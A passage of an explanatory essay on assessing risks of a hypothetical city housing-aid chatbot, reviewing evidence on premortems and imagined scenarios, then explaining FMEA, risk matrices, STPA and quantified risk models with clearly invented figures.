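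Later writers have overstated this result. Klein (2007) wrote in *Performing a Project Premortem* that prospective hindsight increases "the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". But as Collins points out in *The premortem*, the 1989 study counted the reasons without assessing their quality. Someone who gives thirteen reasons instead of ten may have found three real problems or may just have padded the list. Product on Purpose's *Premortem* (2026), a set of instructions for AI agents, warns against exaggerating the figure further into "30% better decisions".

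### The premortem, step by step

Gary Klein, a psychologist who studies how people make decisions at work, based the premortem on prospective hindsight. It has five steps:

1. The leader briefs the team on the plan.
2. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly.
3. For a few minutes, everyone writes down every reason for the failure they can think of. They work separately and include reasons that they would normally keep to themselves as impolitic.
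4. Starting with the project manager, each person reads out one reason that nobody else has given. They keep going round until they have recorded them all.
5. Afterwards, the project manager goes through the list and looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

Much of a premortem is meant to get people to speak. A programmer who doubts the chatbot's way of calculating income has to criticise a colleague's work in an ordinary meeting, but in a premortem the leader has asked for criticism, and a person with nothing to add may look less clever than the others. McDermott (2023), who attended one of Klein's early sessions as a new graduate, remembers feeling pressure to say something insightful, a pressure that would keep a newcomer quiet in most meetings.

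One of Klein's examples is a project to provide software for military planners. During the premortem, a team member who had said nothing in a long kickoff meeting pointed out that one algorithm would take hours to run on some of the laptops in the field. The developers already had a shortcut, which they had been reluctant to mention. The project went on to succeed. The example illustrates how a premortem can help, but Klein picked it, and nobody knows whether the problem would have come up anyway a week later.

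If the city followed these steps literally, it would probably miss some of the harms in its own matrix. "The chatbot project has failed spectacularly" brings to mind a crash, an overspent budget or a scandal in the local paper, but not the 74-year-old tenant, because the city would see his story as part of a success. The leader could instead announce, "The chatbot has met all its targets for a year, and an old man has gone without housing aid because of it."

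### What the experiments on premortems measured

Most of the experiments measured confidence. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of the PreMortem Technique on Plan Confidence*, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) asked 178 university students, in five conditions, to assess a plan for a lockdown during an outbreak of H1N1 flu. By Collins's account, students who imagined that the plan had failed (the premortem group) lost about twice as much confidence in it as those who listed pros and cons, or only cons. When the students then suggested solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group.

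Losing confidence improves judgement only if people were overconfident to begin with. Planners often are, but nobody carried out the lockdown plan, so the experiment can't show whether the students' confidence became more accurate. The recovery in confidence is also a reason for caution, because a team that has just written six solutions on a whiteboard, but hasn't built any of them, may feel safer than it is.

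A smaller experiment had a similar result. In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020) gave 53 students a plan for changing their email passwords within five days of a security breach. Students who imagined the plan had failed lost more confidence than those who imagined it had succeeded or did an unrelated task. In a second experiment, with 43 students, those who did the premortem alone did not differ significantly from those who did it in a group. The sample was too small to rule out a difference, but the result gives a product manager working alone some reason to try the method.

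Paul Schoemaker, who had worked on scenario planning at Shell, studied overconfidence in estimates rather than plans. When people are asked for a range that will almost certainly contain an unknown number, they usually give one that is too narrow. In *Multiple Scenario Development*, Schoemaker (1993) found that people tended to widen their ranges after working through several plausible scenarios. For example, a caseworker who expects between 100 and 200 wrong refusals a year might change this to between 50 and 500 after reading about the cleaner and the home carer. Schoemaker thought the method used another bias to counter overconfidence. People find stories more believable than they should, so they take seriously some outcomes they would otherwise have dismissed.

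The most useful experiment for a product team is in *How to Catch a Black Swan* (Gallop, Willy and Bischoff, 2016), because it measured the quality of the risks people found. As Collins describes it, 101 experienced programme managers and engineers worked in teams of four to six, with each team trained in either brainstorming or the premortem. All the teams then got the same case, in which a navy adds a proximity fuse to a torpedo that previously exploded only on contact. The teams had 45 minutes to identify risks and recommend changes to the plan.

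A panel of senior academics scored the results without knowing which technique each team had used. Risks that scored above 70 for both creativity and plausibility counted as "quality" risks. The premortem teams found significantly more of these, and their changes to the plan were better. They were also more likely to identify the rare, serious problems that people had missed in the historical case behind the exercise. This result is closer to what Klein claimed for the 1989 study, since the panel could compare the teams' answers with what had gone wrong. But the exercise involved only about twenty teams and a single torpedo project, and the risks were mainly to the project rather than to people outside it.

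Practitioners have also reported good results. EFCOG, a group of contractors that run nuclear sites for the US government, reviewed 39 premortems held over almost eight years at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina and recommended the technique. The site had already credited premortems with greatly improving its teams' ability to identify risks, so the review was not an independent test.

### Blaming the weather

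Identifying causes of failure is less useful if people only name causes they can't control. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021), a poster written with Annie Duke and Maurice Schweitzer, reports four studies in which a total of 2,345 people predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set themselves health goals or solved anagrams. Some did a premortem, in which they imagined doing badly and listed reasons. Others imagined doing well, imagined the outcome without being told whether it was good or bad, or imagined nothing. The premortem reduced overconfidence, especially compared with imagining success. But it also led people to blame their failure on things outside their control, such as bad luck, and did not affect whether they acted to improve their results.

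The city's team could do the same. Its members might write that the cleaner lost her flat because she misread the question, her landlord was impatient and rents are too high. These reasons may all be true, but they leave out the decision to multiply one month's pay by twelve. Gandhi's participants were individuals judging their own performance, whereas the city has a team, so a caseworker in the room might correct the programmers. The leader could also ask for at least one reason that begins with "we".

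Even a team that blames itself and lists ways to fix its plan may not adopt the unwelcome ones. *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) followed ten teams, with 68 members in all, on year-long projects to make a computer game. Each team held a premortem early on, and the teams came up with an average of 17.8 reasons for failure and 16.7 ways to deal with them. One of the main reasons was that the games were too complex, with too many levels or branches, yet few teams simplified their designs. There was no comparison group, so some teams might have cut even less without the premortem.

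These game developers are the closest this research comes to a team building an AI product. The Farsight experiment involved people who work with AI, but it measured how many harms they could name, not how well they judged them. There seems to be no controlled test of the premortem with an AI product team, even from 2025 or 2026. Product on Purpose, which packaged the method for AI agents in June 2026, acknowledges that all the evidence comes from people working without an agent. It also sees no strong evidence that premortems improve project outcomes.

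### Imagined events seem likelier

The case against scenarios starts with evidence that imagining an event can make it seem more likely. Shortly before the 1976 US presidential election, Carroll asked 97 students to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning (*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, 1978). (This is not the Carroll who wrote about scenarios in software design.) Students who had imagined a Carter victory thought Carter more likely to win than students who had imagined a Ford victory did, although neither group had learned anything new about the candidates.

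In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but they did not predict a better win-loss record. Some students in both experiments also had to explain the event they had imagined, which made no further difference.

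Carroll attributed the effect to the availability heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Someone who has pictured the cleaner's landlord changing the locks can more easily picture other evictions.

Imagining an event may affect what people do as well as what they expect. In *Self-Relevant Scenarios as Mediators of Likelihood Estimates and Compliance*, Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter (1982) found that people who imagined being arrested, or winning a contest, came to think it more likely to happen to them. The researchers then went door to door, telling some householders about the benefits of cable television and asking others to imagine enjoying them. About 47 per cent of those who imagined the benefits later subscribed, compared with about 20 per cent of the others. The "you" in the AHA! system's vignettes probably strengthens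 this effect.

The wording of a risk can matter in the same way. *Thinking About Low-Probability Events* (2004) describes two experiments in which a defendant claimed to mock jurors that a DNA match was a coincidence. The jurors took this claim more seriously when they could easily imagine other people whose DNA would also match. A finance director may likewise dismiss a risk to "0.01 per cent of conversations" but worry about a risk to "ten families", although 0.01 per cent of 100,000 conversations is ten.

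Trying to imagine many examples of a harm can make it seem less likely if the examples are hard to produce. *The Availability Heuristic*, by Kitzmann and Mistele, describes a 1991 study in which Schwarz and colleagues asked people to recall either six or twelve occasions when they had been assertive. Those who recalled twelve rated themselves as less assertive, despite having more examples, because the last few had been hard to find. Similarly, if the city's team has to write twelve stories about wrong refusals and struggles after the eighth, it may conclude that wrong refusals are rare when it has only run out of ideas.

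Imagining a harm can still improve a team's estimates. If nobody on the team had thought of a cleaner with irregular pay, they were in effect treating her eviction as impossible, so any increase is in the right direction. But imagination raises the estimate for whichever stories the team happens to write, whether the events are common, rare or impossible.

### Three more details

Compare two versions of the cleaner's story:

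- A landlord evicts a tenant after the chatbot wrongly refuses her.
- A landlord evicts a tenant after the chatbot wrongly refuses her. Her pay is irregular, she typed in a busy month's pay, and she has children.

Every case that fits the second version also fits the first, so the second can't be likelier. Call the eviction E and the three details D₁, D₂ and D₃. Then:

P(E, D₁, D₂, D₃) = P(E) × P(D₁ | E) × P(D₂ | E, D₁) × P(D₃ | E, D₁, D₂)

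The vertical bar means "given". Suppose, as before, that one conversation in 10,000 leads to a wrong refusal that ends in eviction. Suppose also that half of the tenants evicted this way have irregular pay, half of those typed their messages in a busy month, and two in five of those have children. These figures are invented. The chance of the full story is 1/10,000 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 2/5, or one in 100,000. Over 100,000 conversations, the city should expect ten such evictions, one of which matches the full story.

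Many people would still find the second version more convincing, because it explains how the refusal came about. Tversky and Kahneman (1983) called this mistake the conjunction fallacy and demonstrated it in *Extensional versus Intuitive Reasoning*. In one experiment, students read about Mr P., a mild-mannered importer with a smuggling conviction who was under police investigation, and ranked several possible findings by probability. For 86 students, one of these was that Mr P. had killed an employee. The other 85 saw the same statement with a motive added, which was to stop the employee from talking to the police.

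Students gave the killing an average rank of 3.17 without the motive and 2.90 with it, where 1 is the most probable. Half of those who saw the motive thought the killing was more likely than Mr P. being a drug addict, compared with 23 per cent of the others. Adding the motive made the killing seem more probable even though it ruled out other reasons Mr P. could have killed someone, such as revenge or self-defence.

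In another problem, 58 per cent of 115 students thought a man picked at random was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack at all. When the age was that of another, unrelated man, 29 per cent of 90 students made the equivalent mistake. Much of the effect seems to depend on the added detail looking like a cause.

Tversky and Kahneman found that a motive or cause tends to have this effect when it offers a reasonable explanation, seems fairly likely in itself, and isn't obvious beforehand. The cleaner's busy month and the missing note in the Portuguese version of the chatbot both meet these conditions. This is a problem for anyone who writes risk scenarios, because the causal steps that let a programmer repair the chatbot are also the details most likely to inflate the estimate.

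Experts, too, can judge an event more likely when it comes with added detail. In 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked professional forecasters about a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union in 1983. Forecasters who judged the break together with a Soviet invasion of Poland gave it a higher probability than those who judged the break alone. As the essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out, each group saw only one statement, so those who judged the break alone can't have taken it to mean "a break without an invasion".

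In the best-known version of this effect, people read a sketch of a woman called Linda and mistakenly judge it more likely that she is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller. *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) tested whether the error disappears when people estimate how many members of a group fit each description. Chandrashekar, Leung, Wong and colleagues (2021) repeated that work with 1,032 people. The error persisted for Linda even when people estimated numbers, but it did not appear for a second character, James. Asking a team "how many conversations in 10,000?" instead of "how likely?" is therefore sensible but may not be enough to prevent the error.

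A team can also make the reverse mistake. Suppose the product manager hears the cleaner's story and asks how many hotel cleaners with two children will type in the wrong month. Very few will. If the team then drops the story, it ignores the other nine evictions in every ten, because it estimated how often that exact example would happen instead of how often that kind of harm would.

### Diagrams have blind spots too

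A more systematic alternative to stories is the fault tree, a diagram that sorts the ways something can go wrong into branches. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested one showing why a car might not start. Its branches were the battery, the starting system, the ignition, the fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism and "all other problems". People imagined 100 cases of a car not starting and divided them among the branches.

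One group of students saw the full tree and put about 39 cases under starting, ignition and vandalism, and 8 under "all other problems". Another group saw a tree without those three branches, so about 47 of their cases belonged under "all other problems", but they put only 14 there. Experienced mechanics came closer but also put far too few cases there.

*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) examined three possible explanations for why people underestimate the causes missing from a fault tree. People may be unable to think of the missing causes, be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. Any of these could also happen with the city's ethical matrix. After filling in thirty cells, the team will probably feel that it has covered nearly everything, although the matrix has no column for wrong advice about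 tenants' rights. Analysts are likely to make Kaplan and Garrick's residual category too small for the same reasons.

Before the newcomers review the grid, they can list ten possible harms using only the description of the chatbot, then check whether the grid has a cell for each. If four have no cell, the team has a better idea of how much the grid leaves out than it could get from the grid itself.

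### Does speculation distract from present problems?

Alfred Nordmann, a German philosopher of technology, has a different objection, about argument rather than probability. In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) criticised people writing about the ethics of nanotechnology for beginning with an "if", such as a future device that lets people control machines by thought, and moving to a "then", an ethical problem that society had to address at once. They ended up treating a speculative device as imminent without asking whether it could be built. Nordmann thought this was wasteful as well as misleading, because people can give only so much attention to ethics, and what they give to incredible futures isn't available for problems that already exist.

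Rebecca Roache (2008) replied in *Ethics, Speculation, and Values* that a ban on speculative cases would leave science without ethical guidance where it may need it most. How much attention an outcome deserves depends on what is at stake as well as how likely it is. In *From Speculative Nanoethics to Explorative Philosophy of Nanotechnology*, Armin Grunwald (2010) conceded that distant visions can't support concrete ethical advice, but thought that philosophers could still examine them and use them to clarify concepts.

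Roache is right that likelihood can't be the only test, but the reply makes it more important to get the likelihood roughly right, because a team can justify working on almost anything if it imagines a terrible enough outcome.

The objection has little force against the cleaner's story, because the city is about to build the chatbot and hotel cleaners already have irregular pay. It applies better to the value scenario about letting agents and screenshots, which depends on several conditions. A team could spend an afternoon on that scenario while eligible residents are giving up today because the application form requires eleven documents. As a precaution, the team can list the conditions at the top of each story and cross them off as they come true. It should also write at least one story about the present system, so that the chatbot's imagined victims don't distract it from people who are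 already badly served at the counter.

### Estimating without the story

On this evidence, the city should use scenarios to find harms and work out how they happen, but not to judge how often they happen. Some versions of the exercise combine these tasks. Miller and Rosenblum (2017), writing for the Atlantic Council, an American foreign-policy institute, recommend a premortem in which participants list reasons for the failure, judge which are at all likely, and then suggest changes. The participants therefore judge likelihood just after imagining the failure, which is probably the worst time to do it.

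The team could separate writing the stories from estimating how often the harms happen without much extra work. One person would rewrite each story as a plain event, such as "the chatbot tells an eligible household that it doesn't qualify". Two or three colleagues who haven't read the stories would then estimate how often this happens. Each would start with whatever the city can count and write down a range before they compare notes.

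In an invented example, 900 of last year's 4,000 successful applicants had pay that changed from month to month. A clerk takes 200 of those 900 files and enters each household's busiest month into a prototype of the chatbot, which wrongly answers "no" for 30 of them. If all 900 households used their busiest month, the chatbot would wrongly refuse about 15 per cent, or 135 households a year. Not all of them would, so 135 is closer to a maximum for this fault than a forecast. It also doesn't measure how many refusals would end in eviction. But the estimate comes from files, so it doesn't depend on how well the cleaner's story was written.

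If there are no cases to count, the team can write a rival scenario. In Carroll's first experiment, imagining either Ford or Carter winning made that candidate's victory seem more likely, so a second story may offset the first one's effect on the estimate. In the rival story, the cleaner gets the same wrong answer, but a colleague at the hotel tells her to apply anyway, and she receives the aid. The rival should be as detailed as the original to make the comparison fair. Even then, the two effects may not cancel out, and the team will have to accept a wide range for its estimate.

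The team can address some harms without estimating how common they are. Adding the missing note to the Portuguese version would take an afternoon, so the team should do it whether the carer's mistake is common or rare. But keeping the caseworkers' counter open costs a salary and an office lease every year, and the finance director will want to know how many tenants need it.

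## How do formal methods analyse the same product?

A formal risk assessment is a documented procedure in which analysts derive risks from a model of the system and usually rank or measure them. The city could use one to check its risk scenarios for the housing-aid chatbot and to give the finance director a numerical estimate of risk. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts work from a list of the product's functions, while in system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), they work from a diagram of who controls what. In a quantified risk model, they multiply the numbers assigned to each step in a chain of events. All scores, counts and percentages for the chatbot in these analyses are invented.

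### FMEA: a score for every failure

The American military developed Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA) in the 1940s. ASQ's *FMEA*, a guide from an association of quality professionals, recommends a team that includes designers, testers and people who deal with customers. The team writes each function of the product as a verb and a noun, such as "state eligibility", and lists the ways the function could fail, called failure modes. For each failure mode, it records the effects, the causes and the existing controls.

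The team then gives three scores, usually from 1 to 10. As *An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods* (2025) describes them, severity (S) reflects the impact of the failure, occurrence (O) its likelihood, and detection (D) the difficulty of detecting it or its cause. Multiplying them gives the Risk Priority Number:

RPN = S × O × D

One row of the city's worksheet might look like this:

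| Part of the worksheet | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Function | State eligibility |
| Failure mode | The chatbot tells an eligible household that it doesn't qualify |
| Effect | The household never applies and falls behind on the rent (severity 9) |
| Cause | The chatbot multiplies a busy month's pay by twelve (occurrence 4) |
| Existing control | Staff try out 50 sample households before launch, all with steady pay (detection 7) |
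| RPN | 9 × 4 × 7 = 252 |

Detection gets a high score here because the sample households can't reveal the fault. The usual scale, which *Online exams and the COVID-19 pandemic* sets out in full, runs from 1 for a failure that is almost certain to be detected to 10 for one that is almost impossible to detect. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, describe the reverse, with 10 for the failures most likely to be detected. On their scale, a failure that nobody would notice, such as the home carer's wrong refusal, gets a 1 instead of a 10, so its RPN is a tenth as large. Yet they still treat a higher RPN as a higher risk. A team that copies a template should check which way its scale runs.

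The team then looks for changes that would lower the highest scores. In ASQ's example, a manufacturer that packages tablets acted on four failure modes with RPNs above 125 and brought them all below that level. The city could have the chatbot ask about pay over a whole year, which might reduce the occurrence score from 4 to 2 and the RPN to 126. If the city also added households with irregular pay to the tests, the detection score might fall from 7 to 3 and the RPN to 54.

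### Two different risks that both score 54

Suppose the chatbot runs on the same server as the housing office's case files, which contain bank statements and medical letters. The team adds two more failure modes to the worksheet:

| Failure mode (invented scores) | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers arrive slowly at busy times | 3 | 9 | 2 | 54 |
| The chatbot reveals other people's case files | 9 | 2 | 3 | 54 |

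The RPN gives a half-minute wait the same priority as a resident's medical letters appearing on a stranger's phone. If the city used the tablet manufacturer's limit of 125, it would not act on either problem.

The tie results from multiplying ranks. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, explain that FMEA scores are ordinal: they rank failures but don't measure the distance between them. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but not necessarily twice as bad. In the English hospitals they studied, a probability score of 5 meant one failure every six months, 8 meant about one a month, and 9 meant one every three or four days. Moving from 5 to 8 therefore represents about six times as many failures and raises the RPN by 60 per cent, while moving from 8 to 9 represents eight to ten times as many but raises the RPN by only 12.5 per cent.

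The product depends on an arbitrary choice of labels for the scales. Suppose the team replaces the severity scores 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on with scores that double at each step (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on). The failures stay in the same order of severity, but the leak now scores 256 × 2 × 3 = 1,536 and slow answers score 4 × 9 × 2 = 72. If the team relabels occurrence instead, slow answers score 3 × 256 × 2 = 1,536 and the leak scores 54. Ranks alone give the team no reason to choose one set of labels over another, so the team can't tell from ranks which risk is greater.

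Shebl and colleagues also report oddities in the RPN's arithmetic that Bowles had pointed out earlier. The RPN runs from 1 to 1,000 but can take only 120 different values, and the highest three are 1,000, 900 and 810. The effect of changing one score by a point depends on the other two. If the city's team is deciding whether wrong refusals deserve a 4 or a 5 for occurrence, the two choices give RPNs that differ by 63, which is more than the leak's entire RPN.

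Shebl and colleagues then compared two FMEAs with hospital incident records. Two hospital teams had done the analyses in 2009, on the use of the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. The hospitals' records for the previous three years contained 22 relevant incidents, and the teams had anticipated the type of failure in 13. Seven of the other nine were omitted doses, the failure staff reported most often, which neither team had listed. For the city, the equivalent of an omitted dose might be a resident who never gets an answer.

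The teams also expected most failures to happen at least once a month, while the staff who reported similar incidents mostly expected them about once a year. The teams may still be right about frequency, since 22 reports are few and staff don't report everything. Their maps of how the hospitals prescribed, gave and monitored the drugs matched what a researcher saw on the wards. The city can therefore expect more from filling in the worksheet together than from ranking the results.

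### Risk matrices and Cox's criticism

According to Quality Magazine, a newer FMEA handbook has replaced the RPN with an "Action Priority" matrix. The magazine also advises giving special attention to any risk with a severity of 9 or 10, which would keep the leak of case files from being overlooked. A matrix avoids multiplying scores, but sorting risks into categories causes other problems.

The ordinary risk matrix has bands of frequency along one side, bands of severity along the other, and a priority in each cell. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, give the example of the UK's National Risk Register, which uses a matrix to compare threats as different as pandemics and cyber attacks. An invented one for the chatbot might look like this:

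| Households affected each year | Loss under $100 each | Loss of $100 to $5,000 each | Loss over $5,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 800 | Medium | High | High |
| 40 to 800 | Low | Medium | High |
| Fewer than 40 | Low | Low | Medium |

Suppose 1,000 residents a year each make a wasted trip to city hall that costs them $20. The matrix gives this $20,000 loss medium priority. Suppose also that 36 households a year each miss out on $4,500 of aid. That loss is $162,000, about eight times as much, but the matrix gives it low priority.

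Cox (2008), a risk analyst, showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that this kind of reversal is a general weakness of matrices. When frequent harms tend to be mild and rare ones severe, as is often the case, a matrix can be "worse than useless", because it can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. Cox also found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, for example less than 10 per cent. Many very different risks end up in the same cell. In the city's matrix, the centre cell contains both a loss of $110 each for 41 households and a loss of $4,900 each for 790 households, although the second total is more than 800 times the first.

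Two of Cox's other criticisms concern how people use the matrix. The priorities are a poor basis for dividing up a budget, partly because they don't include what a remedy costs. A fault that a translator could fix in an afternoon may have to wait behind one that would take a year. Severity is also a matter of judgement when the consequences are uncertain. The cleaner loses nothing from a wrong refusal if a colleague tells her to apply anyway, but she may lose the flat if nobody does. A programmer and a caseworker could reasonably put the same refusal in different columns.

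Cox concluded that people should use matrices with caution and explain the judgements behind them. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) builds on this work and argues for replacing the bands with numerical ranges and probability distributions. The city could still use a matrix to pick out risks that are clearly high or clearly low in both likelihood and severity. For the others, it needs numerical estimates or a method that doesn't depend on likelihood.

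### STPA: losses, hazards and control

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for engineers whose systems can cause accidents even when every part works. The method doesn't involve estimating likelihood. One example is from the car ferries of Washington state. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. The motion of the ferries triggered the device, and the cars were stuck on board until enough tow trucks arrived. An analyst looking for failed parts would have missed this problem because no part had failed.

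The first step is to list losses, which can be anything that stakeholders value and find unacceptable to lose. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, define a loss as a case where a stakeholder's value "is disregarded or violated". That also covers wrongs that cause no setback. For simplicity, suppose the city lists only two losses:

- **L-1:** A household goes without housing aid to which it is entitled.
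- **L-2:** A household takes on a rent it can't afford.

The team then lists the hazards that could lead to these losses. Leveson and Thomas want hazards to describe the state of the whole system, so the team treats the chatbot, the caseworkers and the office's procedures as one housing-aid service:

- **H-1:** The service leaves an eligible household believing that it doesn't qualify (leads to L-1).
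- **H-2:** The service leaves an ineligible household expecting aid (leads to L-2).
- **H-3:** The service leaves an eligible household without an answer it can use (leads to L-1).

By this rule, multiplying one month's pay by twelve is a cause of H-1, not a hazard, because it concerns only one component. The handbook advises against listing causes this early, since analysts who do tend to overlook less obvious ones. The team can turn each hazard into a constraint by reversing it. For H-1, the constraint is that the service must not leave an eligible household believing it doesn't qualify.

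In the second step, the team draws the control structure. People and software with authority go at the top, arrows down represent control actions, and arrows up represent feedback. In words, the city's diagram might contain the following:

| Controller | What it controls | Control action | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | Chatbot | Sets its questions and income limits | Monthly totals of verdicts |
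| City | Caseworkers | Sets their duties and hours | Reports on applications and appeals |
| Chatbot | The applicant's next step | Issues a verdict | The applicant's answers |
| Caseworker | The application | Approves or refuses it | The completed form and any appeal |

An applicant can ignore the chatbot's verdict and apply anyway, so control here doesn't imply obedience. But the diagram already shows a flaw, because residents can appeal only after a caseworker has refused an application. Someone who believes the chatbot's "no" never applies, so the city gets no appeals from the people a wrong verdict harms most. Appeals from other people reach the caseworkers and the city, but nobody has the job of using them to correct the chatbot.

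### Four ways to issue a bad verdict

In the third step, the team examines each control action for ways it could lead to a hazard. Leveson and Thomas list four: a controller may fail to provide the action, provide it when it shouldn't, provide it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stop it too soon or continue it too long. For the action "issue a verdict", the team might write:

| Type of unsafe control action | Invented example |
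|---|---|
| Not provided | The chatbot issues no verdict when an eligible woman who sleeps on her sister's sofa can't enter a rent (H-3) |
| Provided | The chatbot issues a "no" when the household qualifies on its income over the year (H-1) |
| Wrong time or order | The chatbot issues a "no" before the applicant has listed everyone in the home (H-1) |
| Wrong duration | The chatbot's "no" remains in force after an employer has cut the applicant's hours (H-1) |

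The last type applies only to actions that last for some time. The handbook advises checking any rows left empty. An analyst might leave this one empty because a verdict is a single message, but the verdict does have a duration if the reply tells residents not to ask again for twelve months.

Each entry has to state the real situation that makes the action unsafe. Writing "The chatbot issues a 'no' because it misjudges her income" would be a mistake at this stage, because it gives one possible cause and may keep the team from thinking of others. The team also has to keep an entry even if a safeguard exists, because STPA is a worst-case method and analysts have to consider what happens if the safeguard fails.

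The causes come in the fourth step, where the team writes loss scenarios. A controller may act unsafely because it breaks down, follows a bad rule, gets a bad instruction from another controller, or has a false picture of the situation. Leveson and Thomas call this picture the process model. An invented loss scenario for the wrong "no" might read:

> The cleaner's household qualifies on its income over the year, but she enters her pay for a busy month. The chatbot answers "no" because its process model treats every month as the same, and none of its questions could correct this. She believes the answer and doesn't apply, so she can't appeal. The caseworkers never see her case, and the city's monthly totals count her as an ordinary refusal.

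This leads to two requirements: the chatbot must ask whether pay varies, and residents must have a way to challenge a verdict before they apply.

The team also has to write scenarios in which the controller acts correctly but the action doesn't have its intended effect. The chatbot might issue a correct "yes" in letters that the 74-year-old tenant can't read. The city is a controller too, so the team can test its decision to close the counter in the same way. Closing the counter while some eligible residents can't use the chatbot is an unsafe control action that leads to H-3.

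Like a scenario exercise, STPA therefore ends in scenarios, but the team derives them from the control structure and can trace each one back through an unsafe control action and a hazard to a loss. A caseworker could have told the cleaner's story from memory, but might not have mentioned the missing route for appeals. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal structure for this last step, to help beginners who get stuck and to help reviewers find gaps.

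The handbook calls its four types of unsafe control action "provably complete". That claim covers only the control actions in the diagram, and a team can still leave a controller out of it. The handbook also reports that in every comparison with older methods, including a version of FMEA, STPA found all the causes that the others found and many more, at a lower cost. But that summary comes from people who developed and teach the method, and the handbook refers readers to presentations at their workshops for details.

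### Two hundred households, or forty, or four hundred

Nothing in the STPA tells the finance director how many households would lose aid. For that, the team needs a quantified risk model, which supplies the probabilities missing from the scenarios in Kaplan and Garrick's definition of risk. Suppose residents make 40,000 enquiries a year, each from a different household. The chatbot wrongly refuses 2 per cent of them, and a quarter of the people it wrongly refuses give up:

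40,000 × 0.02 × 0.25 = 200 households a year

The team could estimate the first figure from the number of visits to the counter, and the second by trying the chatbot on old files. But the city has never had a chatbot, so the team is guessing the third. If the true share is between 5 and 50 per cent, between 40 and 400 households lose their aid. Reporting only "200" would hide how uncertain the estimate is.

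The share of wrong refusals is uncertain as well. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer picks a random value for each uncertain figure, does the multiplication, and repeats this thousands of times. Suppose the share of wrong refusals could be anything from 1 to 3 per cent and the share of people who give up anything from 5 to 50 per cent, with every value in each range equally likely. The average result is about 220 households, and nine results in ten fall between about 50 and 460. These results only combine the team's guesses and add no new information about residents.

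Multiplying averages can also mislead when the steps depend on each other. Suppose the city asks a cross-section of residents whether they would give up after a "no", and a quarter say yes. The overall result might come from two groups:

| Group (invented figures) | Enquiries | Wrongly refused | Would give up | Households that lose aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent in English | 36,000 | 1.5%, or 540 | 20% | 108 |
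| Limited English | 4,000 | 6.5%, or 260 | 70% | 182 |
| Everyone | 40,000 | 2%, or 800 | 25% | 290 |

The simple calculation still gives 200, but the true figure is 290 because the people the chatbot refuses most often are also the most likely to give up. Residents with limited English make a tenth of the enquiries but are well over half of the households that lose aid. Touzet and colleagues criticise published attempts to quantify AI risk for overlooking such dependencies. They recommend Bayesian networks, diagrams in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it.

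They also reproduce Elisabeth Paté-Cornell's ladder of ways to present uncertainty. On the bottom rung, the city would state only that the chatbot can wrongly refuse people. On the second it would give the worst case, in which every eligible household loses its aid, and on the third a plausible upper limit, such as 400. The fourth rung is a best estimate, which is what the figure of 200 is. The fifth is a single risk curve of the kind Kaplan and Garrick preferred. The top rung is a family of curves, perhaps one from the caseworkers and one from the programmers, so that the finance director can see how far they disagree.

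The city doesn't need to reach the top to make a sensible decision. The share of people who give up has the widest range, so it is the figure most worth measuring. During a trial, the city could ask for phone numbers and later call 100 people whom the chatbot had wrongly refused. These calls would take a few days and would narrow the estimate more than a million runs of the simulation. If 30 of the 100 had given up, sampling error alone would leave a range of roughly 21 to 39 per cent, or about 170 to 310 households a year.

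### Adapting the methods to advanced AI

Engineers developed FMEA for equipment whose parts and functions they could list, which is harder with a large language model. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) keeps the worksheet but broadens the list of failures. Its "AI-FMEA" covers poor data, hallucination, changes in the software tools a model uses, and human problems such as unclear escalation paths. It adds failures in planning and action for AI agents, and communication failures for groups of agents.

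*Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) applies FMEA to agents that are already running. Automatic monitors flag more problems than people can review, so the system ranks them by multiplying severity, probability and exposure, and sends problems in the two most severe levels to a person. Exposure replaces difficulty of detection, which makes sense for problems a monitor has already found. But a score made by multiplying ratings has the same weakness as the RPN unless the ratings measure real quantities.

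Rismani and colleagues tried STPA on three AI systems: a statistical model that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies, a learning algorithm that sets insulin doses, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. They found that the four steps could be applied to AI, but that analysts had to allow for opaque models and complex outputs, more so for some types of AI than others. For the insulin system, the work involved monthly meetings between the lead author and two researchers for eight months.

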